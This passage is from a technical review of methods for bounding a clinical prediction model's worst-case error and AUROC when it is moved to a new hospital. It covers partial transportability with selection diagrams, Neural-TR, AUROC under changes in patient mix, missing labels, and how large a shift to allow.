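A *selection diagram* also marks every variable whose mechanism may differ between a source and the target. Marked mechanisms can differ by any amount, but all others must be identical at both hospitals, which is a strong assumption.

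In the four-group example, suppose the older target has the same error rate in each group as the original source, and the same mix of age and testing as a second source. The two sources then determine the target's overall error rate, which is 13.2%. A quantity is *transportable* if the diagram and the source data determine its value.

The groups' error rates may not carry over to the target if unrecorded frailty affects both who gets tested and which patients the model gets wrong, and the target's clinicians may choose patients for testing differently. In that case the target risk is *non-transportable*, meaning that the same diagram and source data are compatible with different values of it.

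*Partial transportability* means finding an upper limit on the target risk in such cases. The evaluator considers every set of causal models, one for each hospital, that reproduces the source data and keeps the unmarked mechanisms the same. The worst-case risk is the highest target risk across these sets. The evaluator doesn't have to choose a subpopulation share α or odds limit Γ, because the diagram and the source data determine the shift set.

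### Two sources that each share one mechanism

The main worked example of Jalaldoust and colleagues has two yes-or-no variables, x and y, where x affects y and an unrecorded cause may affect both. The classifier predicts the opposite of x.

In an invented clinical version of the example, x is 1 for patients who take a maintenance drug and y is 1 for those who relapse. The classifier predicts relapse for patients who don't take the drug. The target shares the mechanism for relapse with source 1 and the mechanism for taking the drug with source 2.

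At source 1, 77% of patients take the drug. About 6% of them relapse, compared with 79% of the others, so the classifier's error rate is 9.5%. At source 2, only 14% take the drug, and the error rate is 5.5%.

The unrecorded causes could be anything, but they can affect a patient's records in only a few ways. They determine whether the patient takes the drug, and which of four *response types* the patient has:

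- never relapses;
- always relapses;
- relapses only with the drug;
- relapses only without the drug.

Two possibilities for the drug and four for the response make eight kinds of patient. A *canonical model* replaces the unrecorded causes with the shares of these eight kinds. Such models can represent every possible distribution of x and y despite this simplification. Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl used the same idea in the 1990s to bound treatment effects in trials where some patients did not follow their assigned treatment.

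There are therefore 24 unknown shares, eight for each of the three hospitals. They have to satisfy these conditions:

- The shares at each source add up to its recorded frequencies. For example, source 1's treated patients who do not relapse must either never relapse or relapse only without the drug.
- Each response type is as common at the target as at source 1.
- The drug is as common at the target as at source 2, so 14% of the target's patients take it.

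These conditions are linear equations. The classifier's error rate at the target is also linear because it is a sum of some of the shares, so standard software can find its maximum. But no condition requires the target's clinicians to give the drug to the same types of patient as clinicians at either source do.

### The reported 18% is not the worst case

Jalaldoust and colleagues report a worst-case error of about 18% for this classifier, but solving their equations by hand gives a maximum of 95.75%. The table shows a target population that reaches this maximum, with all figures as percentages of its patients.

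| Response type | Share | Take the drug | Do not take it | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never relapses | 72.25% | 0% | 72.25% | 72.25% |
| Always relapses | 18.25% | 14% | 4.25% | 14% |
| Relapses only with the drug | 9.5% | 0% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Relapses only without the drug | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **14%** | **86%** | **95.75%** |

In this scenario, the drug never prevents a relapse. It looks effective at source 1 because clinicians there give it to every patient who would not relapse whether treated or not, and to none who would relapse either way. The target's clinicians give it only to patients who would relapse either way, so the classifier is nearly always wrong.

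The error rate cannot exceed 95.75%. At source 1, 18.25% of patients relapsed without the drug, so at least that share of patients either always relapse or relapse only without it. The classifier gets such patients wrong only if they take the drug, and only 14% of the target's patients do, so it is right for at least 4.25% of the target's patients.

The reported figure is close to the error rate under a simpler diagram, in which no unrecorded cause affects both drug use and relapse. Under that diagram, the target has source 1's relapse rates among treated and untreated patients, so the error rate is transportable and equals 18.6%. Adding a two-headed arrow between drug use and relapse, which represents an unrecorded common cause, raises the worst case to 95.75%.

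The lowest possible error rate in the example is 0%, so the full range is almost uninformative. Data from a randomised trial at source 1 would greatly narrow it. Under the formulas that generate the example, 9.5% of patients assigned the drug would relapse, compared with 90.5% of those assigned no drug. The trial would show that the drug prevents relapses, which would rule out the scenario in the table and lower the worst-case error to 19%.

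### Replacing response types with neural networks

Canonical models soon become too large to use. A yes-or-no variable with two yes-or-no causes has 16 possible response types, and one with five has more than four billion. In larger diagrams, the target risk can contain products of unknown shares, which makes the problem nonlinear. In slides about their paper, Jalaldoust and colleagues call the canonical approach intractable in practice.

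Their alternative, Neural-TR, uses a neural network to calculate each variable from its direct causes and some random numbers. The random numbers stand for unrecorded influences, and variables that share an unrecorded cause receive the same one. The method has three steps:

1. Group the variables that are linked by unrecorded common causes. If a source shares every mechanism in a group with the target, estimate that part of the target's distribution from the source's records and keep it fixed.
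2. Give each hospital its own networks for the remaining variables, but make two hospitals use the same network wherever they share a mechanism.
3. Train the networks to reproduce the source records while making the prediction model's risk at the target as high as possible.

Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the exact solution is the sharp upper bound if the source samples are large enough. In practice, training improves the networks in small steps and may stop before it reaches the maximum, so the reported worst case can be too low, as in the experiment with generated faces.

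The relapse example shows how this might happen. The target uses source 2's network for drug use and source 1's network for relapse, so it has no adjustable parameters of its own. Training can raise the target's risk only by changing how the two networks use their shared random number, without changing the distributions they produce at the sources. Gradual training could easily miss the right arrangement and stop near 18%, although the paper does not report enough to confirm this explanation.

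Jalaldoust and colleagues also tried a Bayesian version, which draws 10,000 possible sets of models that fit the data and reports the highest target risk among them. They found that its bounds matched those from the neural networks. This is weak reassurance, because the highest risk in 10,000 random draws can also be far below the true maximum if only a very unusual set of models reaches it.

### Results on simulated data

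In another simulated example, ten yes-or-no variables directly cause the outcome y. A variable w shares an unrecorded cause with y, and a variable z equals y in 90% of cases and w in the rest. The mechanisms that generate w and the ten causes may differ in the target. The table compares three classifiers, and its last column comes from applying the example's definitions.

| What the classifier uses | Error at source 1 | Error at source 2 | Reported worst case | Exact worst case |
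|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten causes and w | 1% | 4% | 90% | 100% |
| Ten causes only | 20% | 20% | About 20% | 20% |
| z | 3% | 5% | About 5% | 10% |

The first classifier uses w in place of the unrecorded cause, and is always wrong if w becomes its opposite. The last classifier errs only when z equals w and w differs from y, so its error rate is at most 10%, which it reaches if w is always the opposite of y. The slides also give this limit.

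The search therefore underestimated the worst case again, but it still ranked the classifiers correctly and identified the one with the lowest error at the sources as the most dangerous to transfer. A model that uses only the causes of an outcome isn't necessarily the most robust, since a classifier that used z, an effect of y, had a lower worst-case error.

### Coloured digits

The image experiment used handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task was to decide whether a digit was at least five. Colour agreed with the correct answer for 90% of images in one source and 80% in the other, but the relationship could change in any way at the target. Neural-TR gave these worst-case errors:

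| Classifier | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on both sources | 95% |
| Group robust training, which minimises the error in the worse source | 90% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for relationships that hold in every source | 65% |
| Random guessing | 50% |
| Training on grey-scale images | 25% |

These bounds are probably more accurate than the one for the relapse example, because the search is much easier. The only unknown is how often each colour appears with each answer. For each answer, the worst target gives every image the colour that causes more errors. Subbaswamy and colleagues' method can allow the same kind of shift with a single source, by fixing the outcome and letting another variable change.

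Jalaldoust and colleagues also used the search to train a classifier. Their algorithm, called Causal Robust Optimization, finds the worst target for the current classifier, generates data from it, and retrains the classifier to do well on all the targets so far. It stops when the next target is hardly worse than the earlier ones. On the digits, the classifier learned to ignore colour and reached a worst-case error of about 25%, the best possible in the usual version of this dataset, where a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with other training methods is uneven, because only theirs was given the diagram.

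The algorithm's guarantee depends on finding the true worst target each time. In the relapse example, the algorithm chose the classifier that predicts the opposite of x and reported a worst-case error of 18%, but every fixed rule based on x has a worst-case error of at least 95.75%. Predicting by coin toss would guarantee an error rate of 50%.

### Drawing the diagram for a real hospital

The paper's closest example to a clinical application is a simulation of Alzheimer's disease in which the target hospital has no recorded data. The variables are treatments for high blood pressure and depression, blood pressure, the disease, and one of its symptoms. Only the mechanism for blood pressure may differ between hospitals. In the worst case, a model using blood pressure did no better than chance, with or without the treatments. A model using the symptom did better. None of the paper's experiments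 used real patient records.

With real records, the evaluator would have to decide which of dozens of variables cause one another, which share unrecorded causes, and which mechanisms are identical at two hospitals. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that the method applies only to a narrow class of problems because it needs a diagram, and they call compelling real-world applications an important frontier.

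Adding a two-headed arrow or a marker wherever there is doubt can make the bound as uninformative as the one in the relapse example. Leaving them out gives a lower worst case that may be wrong. The guarantees also assume very large samples, so a bound from a few hundred patients would need a separate allowance for sampling error.

### Shifts in directions the sources never showed

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, worked on a similar problem at the same time, but limited the size of the shift. In their model, the outcome is a linear function of the covariates plus noise, and hospitals differ only by a random shift added to the covariates. Unrecorded causes may affect both the covariates and the outcome, so conditional transportability can fail.

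Differences between the sources reveal some of the causal coefficients. If two hospitals differ only in their patients' ages, for example, the difference in their average outcomes shows the effect of age. The effect of creatinine, a laboratory measure of kidney function, remains uncertain if its distribution is the same in every source. Kostin and colleagues call the risk partially identified when the target may shift in a direction in which the sources don't differ. They also have to assume a limit on the size of the causal coefficients to get a finite bound.

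The worst-case squared error is then

risk at a reference source + extra risk from familiar shifts + s²(C + b)²,

where s² is the largest mean squared shift in the new direction, C is the largest possible size of the unknown causal coefficient, and b is the size of the prediction model's coefficient. The last term adds C and b because the true effect could have the opposite sign to the one in the model.

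Suppose a model of length of stay adds one day for each unit of creatinine, while the true effect could be up to two days in either direction. If s² = 1, the new shift could add up to (2 + 1)² = 9 to the squared error. A model that ignored creatinine would have b = 0, so the shift could add at most 4. Even if ignoring creatinine raised the error at the reference source by 2, it would reduce the worst-case total by 3. But with s² = 0.2, the model that uses creatinine would have the lower worst-case total.

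Kostin and colleagues prove that when shifts in directions not seen among the sources are large enough, the best predictor does not use those directions. When these new shifts are smaller, it uses them partially. Earlier methods, such as anchor regression, protect only against shifts in directions already seen among the sources, and their worst-case error rises faster as new shifts grow.

They also tested this on real gene expression data, though not on patient outcomes. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. The training data combined ordinary cells with cells in which one of the three had been knocked out. When the test cells had the same gene knocked out, anchor regression and a related method did best. When some test cells had a different gene knocked out, both did worse than ordinary regression. The predictor designed for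 unseen shifts then did better than all of them, and its advantage grew with the proportion of such cells.

This supports the approach beyond simulations, but the formula depends on a linear model and on limits that someone has to choose. It also excludes shifts that act directly on the outcome, such as the target hospital discharging all its patients a day earlier for reasons unrelated to the covariates.

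### Later work on actions and small target samples

Park and Lee (2025), in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, use selection diagrams to bound the value of actions rather than a prediction model's risk. One of their examples is choosing medicines for heart patients in Boston using data from Houston. The bounds help an algorithm choose which actions to try in the new setting, and it then learns from the results. An evaluator who must judge a model before anyone uses it can't learn from such results.

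Another approach is to collect a few outcomes from the target. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) builds candidate predictors from mechanisms learned at the source, then uses a small labelled target sample to choose among them. In one example, the outcome is roughly the first variable minus the second at the source, and the third minus the second at the target. A predictor can learn subtraction at the source and apply it to different variables at the target. The evaluator does not need to know the diagram for this version, but its main results assume no unrecorded common causes. Its guarantees concern how quickly a new predictor can learn, so they do not bound the worst case for a model that a hospital already has.

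## Why AUROC needs its own treatment

Most of the bounds so far are for a risk, which is an average of individual patients' losses. Hospitals and vendors more often describe a model by its AUROC, and the formulas for worst-case risk do not apply to it.

Write h for a patient's score, X₁ for a random patient with the outcome and X₀ for a random patient without it. Then

AUROC = E[φ(h(X₁), h(X₀))],

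where φ is 1 if the first score is higher, ½ if the scores are equal and 0 if the first is lower. The average is over pairs, so no patient has a loss of their own. A patient who dies after getting a score of 30% ranks correctly against a survivor with a score of 10% and wrongly against one with 60%.

Now suppose that patients like source patient i are wᵢ times as common at the target. If i runs over the source patients with the outcome and j over those without it,

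target AUROC = (the sum over all pairs of wᵢwⱼφᵢⱼ) / (the sum of wᵢ × the sum of wⱼ).

An evaluator could find the worst average loss by sorting patients by conditional risk and taking those at the top. No such order exists for the AUROC, because its formula multiplies patients' weights together and also has them in the denominator. Whether adding a patient of one kind lowers the AUROC therefore depends on the other patients.

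A change in patient mix cannot vary the weights of patients with and without the outcome independently, because adding high-risk patients adds both people who will have the outcome and people who won't. If the weights could vary independently, the search would be easy. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) points out that the worst case would then come from a single pair of groups. In the two-group example, where half the patients have a predicted probability of 10% and half 60%, everyone with the outcome would be low-risk and everyone without it high-risk, for an AUROC of 0. No change in patient mix can produce such a hospital.

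### The same model with a different mix of patients

For the two groups, the AUROC formula reduces to ½(1 + a − b), where a is the high-risk group's share of the patients with the outcome and b is its share of the patients without it. In the table, the model stays perfectly calibrated and only the mix of the two groups changes.

| High-risk share of patients | Prevalence | Brier risk | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
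| 0% | 10% | 0.090 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 15% | 0.105 | 0.676 |
| 38% | 29% | 0.147 | 0.786 |
| 50% | 35% | 0.165 | 0.775 |
| 90% | 55% | 0.225 | 0.591 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.240 | 0.5 |

The AUROC falls as the high-risk share approaches 0% or 100%, because more pairs consist of two patients with the same score. *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models* (2021) suggests reading the AUROC of such a model as a measure of how widely outcome probabilities are spread in the population. When the high-risk share drops from 50% to 10%, the Brier risk improves while the AUROC gets worse, so the group with the highest average loss need not have the lowest AUROC. AFISP, the subgroup search described earlier, selects patients by expected loss, so the AUROC it reports for them may not be the lowest for a group of that size.

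The model's AUROC is 0.5 at a hospital that treats only one of the groups. Any model has an AUROC of 0.5 at a hospital where all patients have identical covariates, because their scores are all tied. If the shift set allows every possible mix, the worst-case AUROC is therefore at most 0.5, and the bound is uninformative.

Limiting the shift can tighten the bounds on the AUROC. With a subpopulation share α of 80%, neither group can become more than 1.25 times as common, and the AUROC stays between 0.742 and 0.786. With α = 60% it can fall to 0.639, and with α = 50% the worst case is again 0.5.

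### Comparing two scores over every mix

With more groups, even checking every mix becomes difficult. Movahhedrad and colleagues express the difference between two models' AUROCs as a ratio of two quadratic functions of the group shares. If the second model gives everyone the same score, the difference is the first model's AUROC minus 0.5. They prove that deciding whether one model is at least as good as another for every mix is coNP-hard, so probably no algorithm can do it quickly in all cases. The proof does not show that checking a single model is equally hard.

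With up to four groups, they find the exact answer. With more, they calculate the difference on a grid of mixes, in which every share is a multiple of 1/m, and correct for the mixes in between. If the smallest difference on the grid is d and the largest within any single group is b, the true minimum is at least

(md − b) / (m − 1).

For example, if m = 10, d = 0.05 and b = 0.20, the smallest difference over all mixes is between 0.033 and 0.05.

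Comparing two models in each group separately is not enough to tell which has the higher AUROC in a mixture of the groups. Suppose three wards have equal numbers of patients, half of whom have the outcome. Model A ranks patients perfectly within each ward but gives everyone in one ward a higher score than everyone in the next. If we pair each patient who has the outcome with each who doesn't, model A ranks all the pairs from the same ward correctly and half of the pairs from different wards, so its AUROC is 0.667. Model B has an AUROC of 0.708 in each ward and in every mixture of them. Model A therefore has the higher AUROC in each ward and in any mixture of two wards, but the lower AUROC when all three are equally common.

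Movahhedrad and colleagues found such reversals in real but non-clinical scores. They compared 35 methods of estimating a language model's uncertainty on four question-answering tasks. In 239 comparisons, one method did better within every task, but 66 of those comparisons reversed under some mix of tasks. The reversals disappeared after the researchers transformed each method's scores to have the same distribution in every task. A hospital should hesitate to do this, because if one ward's patients really are sicker, the transformation removes that information. The results also depended on how the researchers decided which answers were correct.

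A published AUROC can also fail to show how well a model separates patients with the outcome from those without it at a particular hospital. Suppose the AUROC is 0.775, and that 80% of the patients without the outcome were healthy people at a routine check-up, while the other 20% had symptoms similar to those of patients with the outcome. The overall AUROC is then 0.8 times the AUROC against the healthy group plus 0.2 times the AUROC against the symptomatic group. The AUROC against the symptomatic group could be anything from 0 to 1. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) proves that this range is sharp. A symptom clinic would therefore need separate results for symptomatic patients.

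### When outcome probabilities change as well

If the target has supplied its covariates, and positivity and conditional transportability hold, the AUROC is point identified. Li, Gatsonis and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the area under the ROC curve when transporting a prediction model*, developed methods for estimating it. Let X and X′ be two independent target patients and g the outcome probability given covariates at the source. Then

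target AUROC = E[g(X)(1 − g(X′)) φ(h(X), h(X′))] / E[g(X)(1 − g(X′))].

Each pair counts in proportion to the probability that the first patient has the outcome and the second does not. In their 2024 paper on meta-analysis, Steingrimsson and colleagues extend this to several source studies. Their estimators use a model of g, weights on pairs of source patients, or both in a doubly robust combination. The weights can be unstable because each pair's weight is the product of the two patients' weights, so if one kind of patient has a weight of 4, a pair of them has a weight of 16.

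Liu, Mao and Wang (2025), in *An Estimand-Focused Approach for AUC Generalization and Cross-Study Benchmarking*, likewise define the AUROC for a target population chosen in advance. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) estimates the AUROC from unlabelled target data under a tilt model. Both produce estimates rather than bounds, but these estimates are a convenient starting point for a sensitivity analysis, in which the evaluator replaces g with the tilted probability g_γ and recalculates. Steingrimsson and colleagues give the tilted formula for a model's sensitivity at a chosen cut-off, and the same substitution works for specificity and AUROC.

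In the two-group example, a cut-off between the groups has a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 69% at the source. If everyone's odds double, sensitivity falls to 80% and specificity rises to 77%. If everyone's odds halve, sensitivity rises to 89% and specificity falls to 62%. The changes in sensitivity and specificity partly cancel, so the AUROC moves only between 0.757 and 0.785.

That stability depends on every group's odds changing by the same factor. If each group's odds can change separately within the same limits, the AUROC can be anywhere from 0.645 to 0.863, a range almost eight times as wide as with a common factor. The lowest value occurs when the low-risk group's odds double and the high-risk group's halve, which brings their outcome probabilities closer together.

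The next table gives the AUROC under the assumptions used earlier for the Brier risk. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, and the mix stays at half and half.

| Added assumption | Range of the AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 |
| High-risk patients have the outcome at least as often as low-risk ones | 0.5 to 1 |
| 40% of all patients have the outcome | 0.5 to 0.917 |
| Each group's odds are between half and twice those at the source | 0.727 to 0.862 |
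| Both groups' odds change by the same factor | 0.781 |

With no assumptions, the AUROC range is even less informative than the Brier range, because any model that gives at least two different scores could rank everyone correctly or everyone wrongly.

A prevalence of 40% could also arise in other ways. If the outcome probabilities are unchanged and the high-risk share has risen to 60%, the AUROC is 0.75. Under a pure outcome shift, the AUROC stays at 0.775. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* presents fixed predictive values and fixed sensitivity and specificity as alternative assumptions for a yes-or-no marker.

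### The Hellinger certificate for pairs

Weber and colleagues adapt their Hellinger certificate to AUROC by treating a pair of patients as a single record. They assume that the covariate distribution moves by a distance of at most ρ among patients with the outcome, and also by at most ρ among those without it. The distribution of pairs then moves by at most r, where r² = ρ²(2 − ρ²). Let A be the source AUROC, v the variance of φ over source pairs, and k = r²(2 − r²). The target AUROC is at least

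A − 2(1 − r²)√(kv) − k(A − v/A),

provided that r² ≤ 1 − 1/√(1 + A²/v). Prevalence does not appear in the formula, so the bound holds however common the outcome becomes.

In the two-group example, A is 0.775 and v is 0.084. For ρ = 0.1, the lower bound is 0.636 and the upper bound is 0.882. Weber and colleagues' condition on the radius holds up to ρ = 0.64, where the lower bound reaches 0.

We can calculate the exact worst case because there are only two groups. The AUROC is lowest, at 0.650, when the high-risk share falls from 86% to 75% of patients with the outcome and rises from 31% to 44% of those without it. The certificate is slightly lower because it also allows changes to the pairs that could not result from changing the patients with and without the outcome separately. If the outcome probability in each group is fixed and only the mix of groups can change, the lowest AUROC within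 the same distance is 0.735.

The certificate may also need a lot of data. Its finite-sample version assumes independent observations, and two pairs that share a patient are not independent. A test set with 210 sepsis cases therefore provides at most 210 pairs that share no patients, however many other patients it has. At the 99% confidence level that Weber and colleagues use, the allowance for sampling error in the average alone would be about 0.11. Their AUROC experiments used image classifiers, such as one that separates birds from horses, and no clinical data.

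### Missing outcomes and verification bias

If some of a hospital's patients are unlabelled, meaning their outcomes weren't recorded, an evaluator can find the highest and lowest possible AUROC without trying every combination of missing labels. For a fixed number of patients with the outcome, the AUROC depends only on the sum of the ranks of their scores. It is therefore highest when the unlabelled patients with the outcome are the highest-scoring ones, and lowest when they are the lowest-scoring ones. With 1,000 unlabelled patients, anywhere from 0 to 1,000 could have the outcome, so the evaluator has to try 1,001 totals for each bound instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

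*Model Evaluation in the Dark* (Dervovic and Cashmore, 2025) uses a simpler rule, which can fail for AUROC. Its optimistic limit assumes that the model classifies every unlabelled patient (one without a recorded outcome) correctly, and its pessimistic limit assumes that the model classifies them all wrongly. Suppose a model gives half the patients a 5% probability of the outcome and the other half 20%. Outcomes are recorded for 60% of each group, and among those patients the outcome occurs at the predicted rates. The model classifies patients as positive only if their probability is above 50%, so it classifies everyone as negative. The optimistic limit therefore assumes that no unlabelled patient has the outcome, and the pessimistic limit assumes that they all do. These assumptions give AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.55, whereas the true limits are 0.81 and 0.31.

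Dervovic and Cashmore found their own ranges too wide to be useful and recommend a probability distribution instead. They draw the missing outcomes many times from calibrated estimates of each case's outcome probability and calculate the AUROC each time. With 30% of outcomes missing completely at random in six public datasets, the centre of this distribution was typically within about 0.01 of the true AUROC. But calibrating on labelled cases assumes that unlabelled cases with the same covariates have the same outcome probabilities, which is doubtful when clinicians choose whom to test.

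Verification bias arises when only some patients get the definitive test and an analysis leaves out the rest. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (Cho, Matthews and Harel, 2018) reviews AUROC estimators that correct for this bias. They all assume that outcomes are *missing at random*, meaning that the decision to test is unrelated to disease among patients with the same recorded information. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) reports that existing corrections still largely make this assumption.

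AUROC can be bounded without assuming that outcomes are missing at random. Rambachan and colleagues, for example, give a range for the AUROC of a credit score. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also derives ranges when labels are selectively missing, but for trade-offs between algorithms' properties rather than AUROC. No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to give sharp AUROC bounds for verification bias without the missing-at-random assumption.

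The AUROC of a yes-or-no test is easy to calculate because it is the average of sensitivity and specificity. In the heart-scan data used by Arifin and Yusof, the AUROC is 0.56 among patients whose disease status was checked by angiography. If disease is equally common in checked and unchecked patients with the same scan result, the AUROC for all patients is 0.71. If the odds of disease in these two groups can differ by up to a factor of 2, it is between 0.59 and 0.79. With no assumption about the unchecked patients, it is between 0.08 and 0.92. The estimate from checked patients alone is outside the factor-of-2 range, so leaving out the unchecked patients is a stronger assumption than it may appear.

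Wrongly recorded outcomes can also change the AUROC. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) proves that e wrong labels among N cases can change it by at most 2e/N if half of the cases have the outcome. The change can be larger when the outcome is rare. Suppose 210 of 10,000 patients have sepsis and the AUROC is 0.80. If the records wrongly listed 21 of the lowest-scoring healthy patients as having sepsis, the AUROC would fall to 0.73, a drop of 0.07, whereas 2e/N is only 0.004.

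### Finding regions where a model ranks patients poorly

Ren, Győrffy-Kerekes and colleagues (2026), in *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional*, look for low AUROCs within the data instead of bounding them. For each person, they calculate a *localized AUC*, in which pairs of people similar to that person count more. Someone whose characteristics differ from that person's by a tenth of their range on average gets a weight of 0.21, and someone whose characteristics differ by three tenths gets 0.005. They then train a second model to predict the localized AUC from the characteristics, and split people at its median prediction.

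They applied this to PREVENT, a cardiovascular risk model used in American guidelines, with death from cardiovascular disease as the outcome. The training data came from NHANES, an American health survey. Among NHANES participants held out from training, PREVENT's AUROC was 0.88 in the half where it was predicted to perform better. For the other half, the paper gives both 0.78 and 0.73, but only 0.73 lies within the reported confidence interval of 0.69 to 0.77.

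Ren and colleagues then used the same rule to divide 355,122 participants in UK Biobank, a British health study. The AUROC was 0.708 in the low region (95% confidence interval 0.697 to 0.719) and 0.761 in the high region (0.742 to 0.781). The difference between the regions therefore also appeared in another country, although it was smaller. But both regions are broad, and a smaller group within the low region could have a much lower AUROC.

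As with AFISP's groups, a region's AUROC can be low even when the model is correct. In one of Ren and colleagues' simulations, the model being tested had also generated the data, yet its AUROC was 0.69 in the low region and 0.88 in the high region. The low region contained the people whose outcomes were hardest to predict. Ren and colleagues therefore suggest comparing a region's AUROC with the value expected if the predicted probabilities were correct. In the two-group example, the observed and expected AUROCs are both 0.5 within each group, so refitting the model on the same information would not help. If the observed AUROC is well below the expected one, the model probably needs correcting.

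### Good ranking with bad probabilities

Even a reliable bound on AUROC would leave out calibration. Suppose the odds of the outcome double for everyone in the two-group example, and the hospital treats patients whose predicted probability is at least 15%. The AUROC rises from 0.775 to 0.785. But low-risk patients now have an 18% chance of the outcome, and the hospital leaves them untreated because the model still predicts 10%.

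Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, show what AUROC does measure in terms of decisions. If a model is calibrated, its AUROC is an average of its accuracy at hypothetical hospitals that differ only by an outcome shift. Each hospital adjusts the predictions to its own prevalence and classifies patients as positive above 50%. In the two-group example, the average covers a hospital with a prevalence of 26%, where accuracy is 73.6%, and one with 83%, where it is 82.9%. They have weights of 58% and 42%, so the average is 0.775. (The published formula also multiplies the average by one half, which does not fit this example.)

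The prevalences that AUROC averages over depend on the model's scores, so they differ between models. They may all be far from the prevalence at a hospital where 2% of patients have the outcome. The average also treats a missed case as no worse than a false alarm.

Flores and colleagues give an example from eICU, using an established severity score to predict death in hospital. The AUROC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but the predictions were badly calibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for Caucasian patients. They caution that the public data contain too few African American patients to generalise from this result.

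In their alternative, the evaluator specifies the lowest and highest plausible prevalence and the relative harm of the two kinds of error. The score is the model's net benefit, which weights correct decisions by their value, averaged over that range. Unlike AUROC, this score gets worse when the probabilities are wrong in ways that affect decisions. But it is an average over possible hospitals, so a model could score well and still do badly at the hospital that adopts it.

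## How large a shift to allow, and whether the bounds have held

An evaluator can make a worst case look good or bad by choosing the size of the shift. In the four-group hospital, the model's error rate is 10%, and its worst-case error rate over mixes of age and testing depends on the subpopulation share α.

| Subpopulation share α | 80% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
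| Worst-case error | 11.5% | 14% | 16% | 17.5% | 25% | 30% |

A hospital that accepts error rates up to 15% would adopt the model if the evaluator chose 60% and reject it if the evaluator chose 50%, so the evaluator needs to give a reason for the choice that other people can check.

### Ways to choose the size

Li and colleagues suggest setting α to the share of patients in the smallest group that the hospital has to protect. Here the smallest groups each make up 10% of patients, so the worst case is 30%. That figure is useful for the patients in the worst group, but it is far too high as a forecast for a whole hospital, because it would apply only if the hospital treated no one else.

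Clinicians can also give a range of prevalence they find credible, and the exponential tilt converts that range into values of γ. However, the range does not limit which patients the shift affects.

If several hospitals have shared their records, the evaluator can measure how far each is from the source and allow a shift as large as the largest one measured. If the target is no more unusual than the k hospitals already measured, the chance that its shift is larger than all of theirs is 1 in k + 1. That chance is one in three with two known hospitals and 5% with 19. If the known hospitals are the older and younger targets, the largest density ratio is 2, so α is 50% and the worst case is 16%. Small hospitals can inflate the result, because a rare kind of patient may be several times as common in their records by chance.

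The omitted-covariate benchmark for γ can also be used to choose the size of other shifts. Suppose an evaluator of the four-group model leaves out testing and compares patients by age band alone. The expected odds of an error at the older target are then 1.13 times the source odds for older patients and 1.22 times for younger ones. If an unmeasured variable could change the odds in each of the four groups by a factor of 1.22, the worst-case error at the older target would be 15.4%. But in the earlier case where the model erred for 50% of older tested patients instead of 30%, their odds of an error rose by a factor of 2.3 and the overall error rate was 17.2%. The benchmark would have failed in that case because the unmeasured change was larger than the effect of any recorded variable.

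Finally, the evaluator can report the whole curve, as in the table above, and let readers choose how large a shift to allow. *Welfare at Risk* (2025) plots how often a bound holds against the size of shift allowed, using simulated data on how a policy affects the worst-off quarter of people. The true average effect on them in the target population was −0.206, but a bound that allowed for no shift gave −0.091. Such a bound almost never held with samples of 40, 150 or 600 people. The actual shift was fairly small, with a chi-squared divergence (another measure of distance) of 0.08, compared with 0.21 for the older target. A curve is most useful with known hospitals marked on it, since few readers know what α = 40% means.

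### Whether visible shifts predict hidden ones

Leaving out a covariate is informative only if hidden shifts resemble visible ones. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) tested whether they do in *Beyond Reweighting*, using two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social science experiments, with 680 studies at 65 sites testing 25 hypotheses. For every pair of sites, they treated one as the source and the other as a target with known covariates and unknown outcomes, then checked their predictions against the target's real results.

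The 95% prediction intervals adjusted for covariates such as age, gender, education and political ideology contained the target's result much less than 95% of the time, and sometimes less often than unadjusted intervals. Jin and colleagues also cite research on welfare-to-work programmes in which covariates explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

They then compared the sizes of the two kinds of shift:

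- visible shift = the typical difference in a covariate's mean between source and target, in standard deviations;
- hidden shift = the average error at the target of predictions made from the source's covariates and outcomes, divided by the standard deviation of those errors at the source.

The hidden shift was usually smaller than the visible one and tended to be larger where the visible one was larger. The researchers therefore built intervals by adjusting for the covariates and then allowing a hidden shift as large as the visible one in either direction. These intervals reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses. Worst-case intervals based on KL divergence did too, but they were much wider, even though the researchers had used real data to set the radius.

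They attribute this to many small, unrelated causes that make some kinds of people slightly more common at a site and others slightly less common. Such changes have no preferred direction, so they shift every variable, recorded or not, by a similar number of standard deviations.

The same method applies to the older target. Its patients differ from the source's by 0.34 standard deviations on the two covariates, and the errors left after accounting for the groups have a standard deviation of 0.288. Multiplying these gives 9.8 percentage points, so the interval is 13.2% plus or minus 9.8 points, or 3.4% to 23%, which contains the 17.2% that the omitted-covariate benchmark missed.

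However, a prediction model may need a wider interval than the experiments did. Much of the variation in an experiment's results comes from random assignment to treatment, which works the same way at every site, but a prediction model's loss has no such component. The formulas in the paper then imply that, with many covariates, the hidden shift would be smaller than the visible one only about 68% of the time. A 95% interval would need to be almost twice as wide, from 0% to about 32%, which is hardly informative.

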